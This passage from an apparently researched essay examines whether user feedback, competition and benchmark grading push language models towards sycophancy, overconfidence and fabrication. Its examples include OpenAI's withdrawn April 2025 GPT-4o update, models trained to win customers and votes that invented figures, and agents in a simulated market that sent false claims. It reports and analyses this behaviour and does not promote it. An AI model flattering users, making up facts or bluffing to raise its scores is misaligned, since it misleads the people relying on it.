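Better-targeted refusals might still lower satisfaction. The averages imply scores of about 3.75 for true answers and 3.0 for false ones. If a system that gives nine true and nine false answers replaced two of the false ones with explained refusals, its average score would fall by about 0.12 points, even though it would mislead users less often. This assumes that users don't find out which answers are false. Warren and colleagues' participants gave low ratings after learning of an error, which suggests that refusals could score higher than false answers if users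 do find out.

Bids of real money are better evidence of demand than ratings. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool attempting ten diagrams, with one, three or five errors. Participants then bid real money to use the tool on new tasks, with a 50-cent reward for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. If the error rates stayed the same, the tool would be worth 45 cents per use after one error and 25 cents after five. Bids therefore fell by only 6 cents when the tool's value fell by 20, although participants had to write their own prompts, and doubts about their own skill may have kept the higher bids down.

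Evidence from ordinary use is harder to interpret. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said that encountering false answers had not changed their trust, and 31% reported a significant loss of trust. Some became more cautious but used ChatGPT as much as before. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) found that undergraduates tended to leave when ChatGPT repeatedly apologized without correctly fixing its error, while those who had received inconsistent answers were far less likely to leave. The latter finding may arise because students who stay longer have more chances to receive inconsistent answers, so it doesn't show that those answers kept them there.

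In chat logs, some users repeatedly ask a chatbot to do something it can't, such as read a web page, and it responds as if it had. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) suggests that users may leave after an obvious failure but return after a fabricated success. If so, they are directly selecting for false claims of competence. However, the logs would look the same if users were equally likely to return in both cases but only those who got a fabricated success repeated their request.

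### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have people choose repeatedly between a calibrated AI assistant and one that overclaims. The closest experiments assign each person an assistant or vary something other than calibration. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) let people choose among several AI advisors or none, but the advisors differed in how well their decisions and reasoning matched the person's values. People's preferences changed between reading the advisors' answers and choosing an advisor for new tasks, so ratings of answers may not predict which system people will use.

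*Adjust for Trust* (2025) simulates assistants that state confidence levels drawn evenly from 50% to 95%. The calibrated assistant is right as often as its stated confidence implies, or 72.5% of the time on average. The overconfident one states the same confidence levels but is right only 65% of the time on average. If people chose between these two, they might prefer the calibrated assistant just because it is more accurate.

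A test of selection would need two assistants that give the same answers and differ only in stated confidence. One could state its true chance of being right, between 50% and 95%, while the other always states 95%. The task should also reward calibration. For example, participants could gain $1 by acting on a right answer, lose $2 by acting on a wrong one and get nothing if they don't act, so that acting pays on average only if the answer has more than a two-thirds chance of being right. Someone who trusts the calibrated assistant would then act on 63% of its answers and earn an average of about 27 cents per question, while someone who trusts the overclaiming assistant would act on every answer and earn an average of 17.5 cents.

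Participants would choose an assistant before each question, with feedback that is free, for sale or absent. The number of rounds would depend on the size of the overclaim. Here the overclaim averages 22.5 points, and participants would need about 16 checked answers to detect it, by the same rough calculation that gave 80 for a nine-point gap. A control group should choose between two identical assistants with different names, because people may settle on one out of habit. The share of participants who stay with each assistant or switch between rounds would give a direct estimate of the growth factors in the market-share equation.

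## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the demand for agreeable chatbots

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Feedback from ordinary users had helped to cause the change. The fault was sycophancy rather than overconfidence. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, but it doesn't mention how certain the model sounded. The episode still bears on overconfidence because it shows that training on users' approval can produce a fault that launch tests miss, and that a developer can reverse it.

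### What changed in training

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024. For each, it used reinforcement learning that rewarded answers for being correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's published rules for its models, and popular with users. The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the model's memory of users and how recent its data was.

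Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose flattery lowers an answer's score on the main signal by 0.1 and raises its score from user feedback by 0.3. If user feedback makes up 10% of the total reward, flattery lowers the total by 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.06, so training discourages it. If a change raises the share to 20%, flattery lowers the total by only 0.02. If a second change raises the share to 30%, flattery increases the total by 0.02, and training makes it more common.

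In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier the same week, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. People usually click thumbs-up or thumbs-down just after reading an answer, before they have acted on it. Willison (2025) highlighted a Reddit user's report that ChatGPT had said a plainly absurd business idea was genius and recommended putting $30,000 into it. Someone who believed such advice might click thumbs-up immediately and lose the money months later.

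The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI offered no experiment that isolated the new signal's effect. It said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift.

### Why the update launched, and how OpenAI withdrew it

The new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests. OpenAI then gave it to a small number of users in A/B tests, comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users, and those who received it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and no launch test measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' concerns and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

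The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching the problem because they counted thumbs-up clicks, which the model's training had just rewarded. A model that had learned to please users would do well on them.

*OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, The Decoder's summary of a *New York Times* investigation, gives a harsher account. It reports that the winning version, known internally as "HH", did best because its users came back more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that it was too sycophantic, and managers approved it anyway to prioritise engagement. The accounts differ on how clear the warning was, but agree that users' behaviour in the tests favoured the sycophantic version.

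OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. That version was not especially candid either. According to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), the company's leaders had been receiving puzzling emails since March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had.

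None of these accounts mentions users leaving because of the flattery. OpenAI corrected the model in response to public complaints and on its own judgement, despite favourable usage figures from its tests. It also promised that concerns about a model's behaviour, including hallucination and reliability, could block a launch even when A/B test results looked good. Until then, it had used its hallucination tests more to track progress than to stop releases.

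### The return of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Other users complained about broken workflows. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) describes a question-and-answer session with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that quickly filled with complaints.

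Three days after the launch, Altman said that GPT-4o would return and admitted that removing models so suddenly had been a mistake. OpenAI soon made GPT-4o a default option for all paying users and promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer. Its announcement, quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*, said that the model would add small touches such as "Good question" and that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Some customers didn't want a warmer model. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, objected that "Great question!" was now appearing in answers where it hadn't before.

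The intense protest probably didn't reflect a large majority. When Surge AI, a company that supplies human ratings, had evaluators compare the two models, 48% preferred GPT-4o, 43% preferred GPT-5 and 9% had no preference. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which Fortune (2026) put at about 100,000 people. The percentage understates the model's appeal because OpenAI had restored it only for paying users. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it.

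OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, but said that feedback from the model's admirers had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. Competition seems to have contributed to these changes. The Decoder reports that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange", citing the greatest competitive pressure the company had ever faced. GPT-5 wasn't connecting with users emotionally, and OpenAI wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

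In August, people wanted GPT-4o back, which is evidence of demand for warmth. A chatbot can be warm without endorsing bad ideas. The version people wanted back was also not the one OpenAI had withdrawn in April. Finding out whether people want agreement itself requires experiments that vary how much a chatbot agrees with them.

### Two studies in which people preferred agreement

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues had 800 people talk with a version of GPT-4o about a conflict from their own lives. The researchers told the model to treat the person's actions as reasonable and justified for half of the participants, and as unreasonable and unjustified for the rest.

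After eight rounds of conversation, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated its answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it more, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. They were also more convinced that they had been in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Few seem to have recognised the flattery, since people described the sycophantic version as objective or fair about as often as the critical one.

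Each person used only one version, so nobody chose between them. The critical version was also instructed to find fault, so some of the 13% difference may reflect dislike of an AI that always argued the other side.

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people briefly discuss a personal situation with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o: one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic version, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

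In a separate three-week study of 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned some participants to a sycophantic AI for 12 conversations. These participants consistently found their conversations more helpful than people with a neutral or challenging AI did, and they felt increasingly understood. But they became less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral AI did.

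### A larger experiment in which more sycophancy didn't sell

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave about 1,500 people ten decisions each, drawn from a set of 30. These included how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and how much tax someone owed, and most affected participants' earnings. People first said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions alone, some after talking to an ordinary chatbot, and some after talking to a chatbot with an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning.

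The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, as 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. The extra instruction increased this to 77%.

Conlon and Schwardmann measured polarisation as the gap between the final choices of people who had initially leaned in opposite directions. Talking to the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, probably because even a flattering chatbot mentioned some points that people had overlooked. Of the 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected such a chatbot to widen the gap. With the more sycophantic version, the gap was about the same as without any AI.

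People liked the more sycophantic version slightly less. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose the same chatbot for a later conversation, though this difference was only marginally significant. The researchers honoured that choice for a random 1% of participants. The results are stronger evidence that people don't want more sycophancy than that they dislike it.

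Participants, who did not know which model they had used, also preferred GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o by 5.6 percentage points on the same choice. But both models followed the same instructions to be friendly and brief, which may have hidden much of the personality that GPT-4o's admirers missed.

To see how sycophantic the models on the market were, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the experiment's opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, but none was as sycophantic as the version with the extra instruction. Sycophancy had risen only slightly since 2024, and the trend was not statistically significant. At that rate, models would take about ten years to match the version with the extra instruction.

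Sycophancy could still affect demand even if the trend is flat. If companies have already found the level that users like best, competition would keep them there. The models in the comparison also ran under the researchers' own instructions, whereas companies can make their products more or less agreeable by writing different instructions.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Subject of conversation | Alternative to the sycophantic AI | Measure | Result for the sycophantic AI |
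|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | A conflict in the user's own life | An AI told to find the user's actions unjustified | Rated likelihood of using it again | 13% higher |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | A personal situation | A neutral AI and a challenging AI | Which AI to continue talking to | Chosen by 54.6% |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Economic decisions | An ordinary, mildly sycophantic chatbot | Wanting the same chatbot again | 1.5 points lower |

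The studies' results may differ mostly because they compared different levels of agreeableness. Cheng and colleagues report that their sycophantic AI endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do. They therefore compared roughly the usual amount of agreement with far less, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared the usual amount with more. Ibrahim and colleagues' neutral AI was also less agreeable than an ordinary product, because a second step removed any validating language from its answers.

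People may like a moderate amount of agreement, which would explain all three results. Suppose users are happiest when 65% of a chatbot's arguments support their side, and they choose whichever chatbot comes closest. They would prefer a chatbot at 77% to a neutral one at 50% or a challenging one at 20%, but would like one at 62% best. The 65%, 50% and 20% figures are invented. Adding an ordinary chatbot to Ibrahim and colleagues' three options would test this directly.

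The task probably matters too. A person describing a quarrel with a friend may want sympathy, while one calculating a tax bill wants the right figure. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people were more interested in consulting AI about decisions with a correct answer and less interested when the decision was moral. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may have stronger effects on questions closer to a person's identity. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) found a similar division in Reddit discussions, where many users resented constant praise but people dealing with trauma or isolation often sought it out.

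The sizes of the effects are hard to compare because the studies measured different things. A 13% higher rating for likely future use does not mean that 13% more customers would return. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants chose whom to continue talking to after three short exchanges, a choice that had a real but small consequence and is not equivalent to buying a subscription.

Together, the experiments suggest that a company would lose users by making its chatbot relentlessly critical and would gain little by making it more flattering than its rivals, at least for practical decisions. For personal advice, the level of agreement that attracts the most users could be higher.

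### From agreement to certainty

A preference for agreement differs from a preference for certainty. A sycophantic chatbot sounds sure when it endorses a confident user's plan, but it may endorse an anxious user's doubts just as readily. When a user wrongly disputes a correct answer, an overconfident chatbot would stand by it, while a sycophantic one might drop it. Noshin and colleagues quote a Reddit user who complained that ChatGPT would give an answer about medicine or car repairs and then completely reverse it. Such reports are anecdotes, and a changed answer can also be a correction.

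Sycophancy can still produce overconfidence if a chatbot changes its answer without lowering its confidence. Suppose a chatbot states 80% confidence in each of 100 answers and gets 80 right. Users wrongly dispute ten of the correct answers, and the chatbot adopts theirs with the same 80% confidence. It is then right 70% of the time and overconfident by ten percentage points.

Sycophancy can also make users overconfident. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the more sycophantic chatbot made people more certain of their decisions than the ordinary one did, but it seemed to reduce their errors less on questions with a correct answer. People still found it slightly less useful, so the extra certainty did not make them prefer it. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study, people with the sycophantic AI were no more certain of their views than people with the neutral one. They were more inclined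 to ask it for advice mainly because they felt understood. Neither experiment varied how sure the chatbot sounded about its own claims, so a confident tone could still attract users for other reasons.

Training on user feedback could also make models overconfident. If people click thumbs-up more often on confident answers, a reward based on those clicks will favour confidence, much as reward models already do. But users would be less likely to force a reversal than they were with flattery. Anyone can recognise flattery when a chatbot calls an absurd business plan genius, and users complained about GPT-4o within a weekend. Modest overconfidence becomes apparent only when someone checks dozens of answers. Users might never complain about it, so a developer would probably have to test for it before launch.

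## Language models trained to win customers, votes and readers

OpenAI changed several parts of GPT-4o's training at once, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of competing for approval. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested that effect directly by training language models to win customers, votes and likes, then checking whether the models made more things up. Moloch is the writer Scott Alexander's name for competition that leaves everyone worse off.

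### Three contests and a simulated audience

In the sales task, a model read an Amazon description of an electronics product and wrote a one-paragraph pitch. In the election task, it turned the biography of a candidate for the US Congress into a short speech. In the social media task, it wrote a post about a news article. Its instructions were to stay faithful to the source. Each task had 1,024 sources for training and another 1,024 for testing.

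OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 characters, each with a short biography. El and Zou's examples include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two competing messages, wrote down its thoughts and picked one of the messages. The characters never saw the source, so they couldn't tell whether a claim was true.

El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model wrote two messages for each source, and training made the one that most of the audience preferred more likely. The second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what the characters had written about the messages. Its loss was

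L = −log π(m_y | a) − λ Σ_i log π(t_i | a, m_1, m_2)

where π is the probability the model assigns to a text, a is the source, m_1 and m_2 are the two messages, m_y is the winner and t_i is the i-th character's comments. El and Zou set λ to 1. Rejection fine-tuning uses only the first term. Neither method rewards truth, except through the audience's choices.

A larger model, GPT-4o, then checked the test messages for faults. It tested for misrepresentation by checking whether a pitch involved the kind of unfair or deceptive practice that American consumer law forbids, and for disinformation by looking for numbers that were not in the source. It also checked for populist language and encouragement of unsafe behaviour.

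### How much the models made up

The table shows how often each trained model beat its untrained version, and how often their messages contained the fault in question.

| Task and fault | Model and training | Win rate | Fault rate before | Fault rate after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen, rejection | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% | +57% |
| | Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% | +40% |
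| | Llama, rejection | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% | +6% |
| | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen, rejection | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22% |
| | Qwen, text feedback | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% | +27% |
| | Llama, rejection | 54.2% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26% |
| | Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen, rejection | 55.4% | 1.66% | 3.97% | +139% |
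| | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% | +189% |
| | Llama, rejection | 52.8% | 7.78% | 6.64% | −15% |
| | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% | −29% |

The relative changes look large partly because the starting rates were low. Qwen's 57% increase in misrepresentation was a rise from about 9 misleading pitches to about 15 out of 1,024, a difference that chance could easily produce. The clearest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where text feedback raised the number with invented figures from about 17 to 49. One post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, when the article gave it as at least 78.

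Llama's posts are the exception, because they won more often after training yet fewer of them contained invented numbers. Becoming more popular therefore doesn't always mean becoming less truthful. Across all the checks, faults increased in 18 of 20 comparisons, which is better evidence than any single sales figure, although the comparisons aren't independent.

The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% increased misrepresentation by only 5.7%.

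El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience whose members were defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more often, and misrepresentation rose by an average of 18%, but election disinformation did not change on average. Qwen's text-feedback version won 57.8% of its sales contests, far more than with the first audience, while its misrepresentation rose by only 6%.

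### Did the false claims sell the products?

El and Zou also tested the sales pitches on 38 people, who compared pairs of pitches for 49 products. Llama wrote one pitch in each pair before training and the other after training with text feedback. Participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, almost exactly the rate in the simulation. The result is statistically significant if every choice is treated as independent, but this overstates the certainty because the same people and pitches recur.

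The test shows that pitches trained on a simulated audience can also appeal to real buyers, but not that falsehood made them appealing. At a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, only about one of the 49 trained pitches would have been misleading. The simulation doesn't show that either. Even if every misleading pitch had won all its contests instead of half, Llama's win rate would have gained only 1.3 percentage points from them, and it rose by 5.9.

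Most of the gain must therefore have come from something else, such as livelier writing or boasts too vague to count as false. For example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention the case's material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch praised its "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it specified silicone, which wasn't in the product description.

It is also unclear how much of the increase in falsehood was caused by the audience's preferences. Qwen's misrepresentation rose even though its sales barely did, so some of the increase could be a side effect of further training. El and Zou did not include a baseline model trained on a randomly chosen message from each pair, which would have been similar to the neutral condition in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market.

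*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) comes closer to separating the effect of rewarding persuasion from that of further training. Using a reward model to make chatbots more persuasive increased their persuasiveness by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Supervised fine-tuning of the same models raised accuracy by 4.89 points and had no significant effect on persuasiveness. Rewarding persuasion can therefore make a model less accurate, even though further training alone doesn't have to.

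### From small models to larger ones

El and Zou's models were small, and each went through one round of training. Companies can train repeatedly as their rivals improve, which could either increase the effect or give customers time to discover it. El and Zou note that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrication.

Larger models also make false claims while competing, even when they haven't been trained to win. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,583 emails between AI agents, based on 13 frontier models, that ran rival vending-machine businesses in a simulation. The researchers classified 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, and about 65% of those contained false factual claims. More capable models were no less likely to send misaligned emails.

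Many of the false claims look more like unjustified certainty than lying. Agents made 137 false claims about payments, all of which they could have checked in a ledger, and they made 73% of them within a simulated day of reading it. The main classifier had summaries of the agent's reasoning for 131 emails with false claims and found no stated intent to deceive in any of them, though such summaries can omit intent. Li, Acquisti and colleagues did not measure how often the same models make false claims without competitors, so competition may not be the cause.

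### How the same contests could measure overconfidence

None of these experiments measured stated confidence. A false pitch can be hedged, and El and Zou's checks would class a true pitch as harmless even if it expressed more certainty than the evidence justifies.

A modified sales task could measure overconfidence directly. The model would answer buyers' questions instead of writing pitches. For each question, such as whether a charger works with a particular phone, it would also state the probability that its answer is right. The researchers would know the correct answers, but the product descriptions would leave some doubt. Simulated buyers would choose between two versions of the same answer that differed only in stated probability, and the researchers would train the model on the versions the buyers chose.

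For the final test, the researchers would keep the original answers and have the model restate only its confidence. Accuracy couldn't change, so any rise in average confidence would be a change in calibration. If 70% of the answers were right and average confidence rose from 75% to 88%, overconfidence would grow from 5 to 18 percentage points. This measurement would use all 1,024 test answers, so it could detect a modest shift more reliably than a count of a dozen misleading pitches.

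The experiment would need a control model trained on randomly chosen winners. It should also include buyers who learn whether the charger worked and remember which seller misled them. In Sah and colleagues' study, human advisors no longer benefited from overconfidence when feedback was free, and including these buyers would test whether the same happens to a model in training.

### When competition can protect the user

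Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, prove that competition can help users even if every provider's goals differ from theirs. The result requires that some weighted average of the providers' goals come close to the user's own, even if no single provider's goals do.

Their main example is a doctor choosing between drugs with advice from AI models that drug companies built. Each company wants patients to recover but also to sell its own drug. In this version, which uses invented numbers, drug A is better for the patient.

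| Doctor prescribes | Value to doctor | Value to company A | Value to company B | Companies' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Drug B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Company B would rather the doctor prescribed the worse drug. But one company's lost sale is the other's gain, so the biases cancel in the average. In general, the condition is that for every action and every state of the world,

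|Σ_i w_i U_i + c − u| ≤ ε

where u is the user's payoff, U_i is provider i's payoff, the weights w_i are non-negative and add up to one, c is a constant, and ε is the remaining mismatch. In the example, both weights are one half, and c and ε are zero.

Suppose the user tests all the models and then uses the one that serves her best. If she were doing much worse than she would with a perfectly aligned model, one that shared her goals exactly, any provider could win her over by offering such a model. This would raise both her payoff and the weighted average of the providers' payoffs. At least one provider would gain by offering one, so the original situation could not be stable. In this example, if the doctor were prescribing drug B, company A could raise its payoff from 0.1 to 0.9 by giving honest advice.

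Allowing for the mismatch, the user does at most 2ε worse in any stable situation than she would with a perfectly aligned model. The same bound holds if she consults all the providers before each decision, as long as a perfectly aligned model could tell her enough to identify the best action.

Consulting several models isn't enough if their providers ignore one another. In another of Collina and colleagues' examples, a judge gets 2 points for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and two thirds of defendants are guilty. The prosecution's AI calls everyone guilty, while the defence's AI clears every innocent defendant and half the guilty ones. The judge averages 5/3 points, the same as she would get by convicting everyone without advice. If the two sides respond to each other's strategies, she averages the full 2 points.

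### A bias that every provider shares

The guarantee weakens if all the providers have the same bias, because no weighting can cancel it. Suppose every provider benefits when users act on its answers, perhaps because they then come back with more questions. As in the missing experiment with two assistants, a user gains $1 by acting on a right answer and loses $2 by acting on a wrong one. Each provider counts the user's payoff as its own and adds 60 cents whenever she acts.

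With calibrated advice, the user would earn about 27 cents per question, compared with 17.5 cents if she acted on every answer. But every provider wants her to act every time, because even on the least reliable answers, which have a 50% chance of being right, her average loss of 50 cents is smaller than the provider's 60-cent bonus. If all the providers claim 95% confidence in every answer, none gains by becoming honest. The user knows the claims are inflated, but she has no better source of information, so she earns only 17.5 cents.

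Collina and colleagues also suggest that the condition could arise by accident if every developer aims for the user's goals but errs in a different direction. The errors must be independent and average out to zero. With two possible actions and two states of the world, their formula requires 254 providers to guarantee a 95% chance that ε is at most 0.1. Fewer may be enough in practice, but few markets have close to that many independent developers.

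Existing models also make many of the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If three forecasters have independent errors of similar size, averaging their forecasts reduces the typical error by 42%. At a correlation of 0.77, the reduction is only 8%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more errors, so the problem may grow as models improve.

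A user who takes a majority vote among models can do worse than one who relies on the best model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the correct answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote did not always select it.

These are factual errors rather than differences in what providers want, so they test the condition only indirectly. There is weaker evidence that models are confident in the same wrong answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models sometimes were, but the comparison included only 12 shared errors and was not statistically significant. Some models are underconfident, as ConfidenceBench found for Claude Opus 4.6, and could offset the overconfident ones. The theorem, though, depends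 on whether any provider benefits from making users more cautious.

The guarantee can also fail when users differ. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) shows that if each provider must offer everyone the same model, all the providers may reveal almost nothing useful. A provider might withhold information that would help most users because it dislikes what a few would do with it. Letting providers tailor their models to each user restores the guarantee under a condition similar to the original one.

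Collina and colleagues' theory differs most from El and Zou's experiment in what customers know. The theory assumes that the user knows how each model behaves and draws the right conclusions from its answers, whereas El and Zou's buyers see only two pitches. It also assumes that providers care about what the user does, not about being chosen. If providers cared only about being chosen, a user who could judge them perfectly would reward honesty even if all the providers had the same bias. But someone who can't easily detect modest overconfidence is more like El and Zou's buyers than like the user in the theory.

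## Benchmarks that reward guessing over admitting ignorance

People who can't judge an AI model's reliability for themselves can look up its scores on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers and leaderboards use to compare models. But most benchmarks give zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this encourages models to bluff. Hallucination is the field's word for plausible falsehoods that language models produce.

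### Why models invent facts and go on inventing them

Hallucination begins in pretraining. Kalai and colleagues consider a test in which the model's own probabilities are used to sort a list of statements, half true and half plausible inventions, into true and false. They prove that the model generates falsehoods at a rate at least about twice its error rate on this test, as long as it is well calibrated and there are many more ways to be wrong than right. If such a model missorts 10% of the list, at least about 20% of the statements it generates will be false.

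Correct birthdays are hard to tell from incorrect ones because nothing else about a person reveals the date. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. These errors arise before any user or customer sees the model.

Later training could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know, but doing so would lower its score on most benchmarks, which give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right, giving it earns 0.3 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Guessing has the higher expected score whenever the answer has any chance of being right.

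Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of the 100 questions on a benchmark that counts only correct answers, and a guess on any of the other 40 has a 30% chance of being right. The model that answers "I don't know" to those 40 scores 60 and gives no wrong answers. The model that guesses scores 72 on average and gives 28 wrong answers. A company that launches whichever model scores higher will launch the one that guesses.

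Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has another model rate answers from 1 to 10, but under its instructions an admission of ignorance may still score below a fair answer that contains a falsehood. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that grading can affect behaviour more directly when a benchmark is also used for training. Developers use GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, as a source of rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model that declines to give a number earns the same zero as one that gives the wrong number.

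Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives; they did not train identical models under different grading rules to see which guessed more. Guessing also differs from overconfidence. A model that answers "30 September, but I'm only 30% sure" has guessed and may be perfectly calibrated. A benchmark that grades only the date neither rewards nor penalizes the caveat. The pressure towards overconfidence comes from guesses that the model states without a caveat, which readers take as confident.

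### A penalty that the test announces

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence threshold, t, to the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

from answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. An agent deciding whether to accept a job faces the same choice.

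At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (Kalai and colleagues print 2, but their formula gives 3). A model that is 30% sure has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points if it guesses, compared with 0.3 under plain grading. The table applies the rule to the two models with equal knowledge.

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Model that guesses | Model that abstains when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
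| 0 (plain grading) | 0 | 72 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 44 | 60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −12 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −180 | 60 |

Some exams for people already penalise wrong answers, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that tests for language models should state the confidence threshold, t. Otherwise, developers have to guess how cautious to make their models, and a model that suits a strict test will do badly on a lenient one. A model that is given the threshold can adjust to it. Testers can also vary t to learn how confident a model is. If the model answers a question when t is 0.5 but declines when t is 0.75, its confidence is probably between the two. This comes close to scoring stated probabilities directly, as forecasting contests do.

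They also want the rule added to established benchmarks, such as the software repair test SWE-bench. They argue that a few specialised hallucination tests can't outweigh the many prominent ones that reward guessing. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently, now has a similar version of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic benchmark. It uses multiple-choice questions from the exam and adds an option to decline.

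### A test on which guessing can cost points

Artificial Analysis also runs a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 factual questions on business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. Models answer from memory, without searching the web. A prompt reproduced in *Beyond Confidence* (2026) instructs models to give only the answer, but adds that it is better to admit not knowing than to be wrong.

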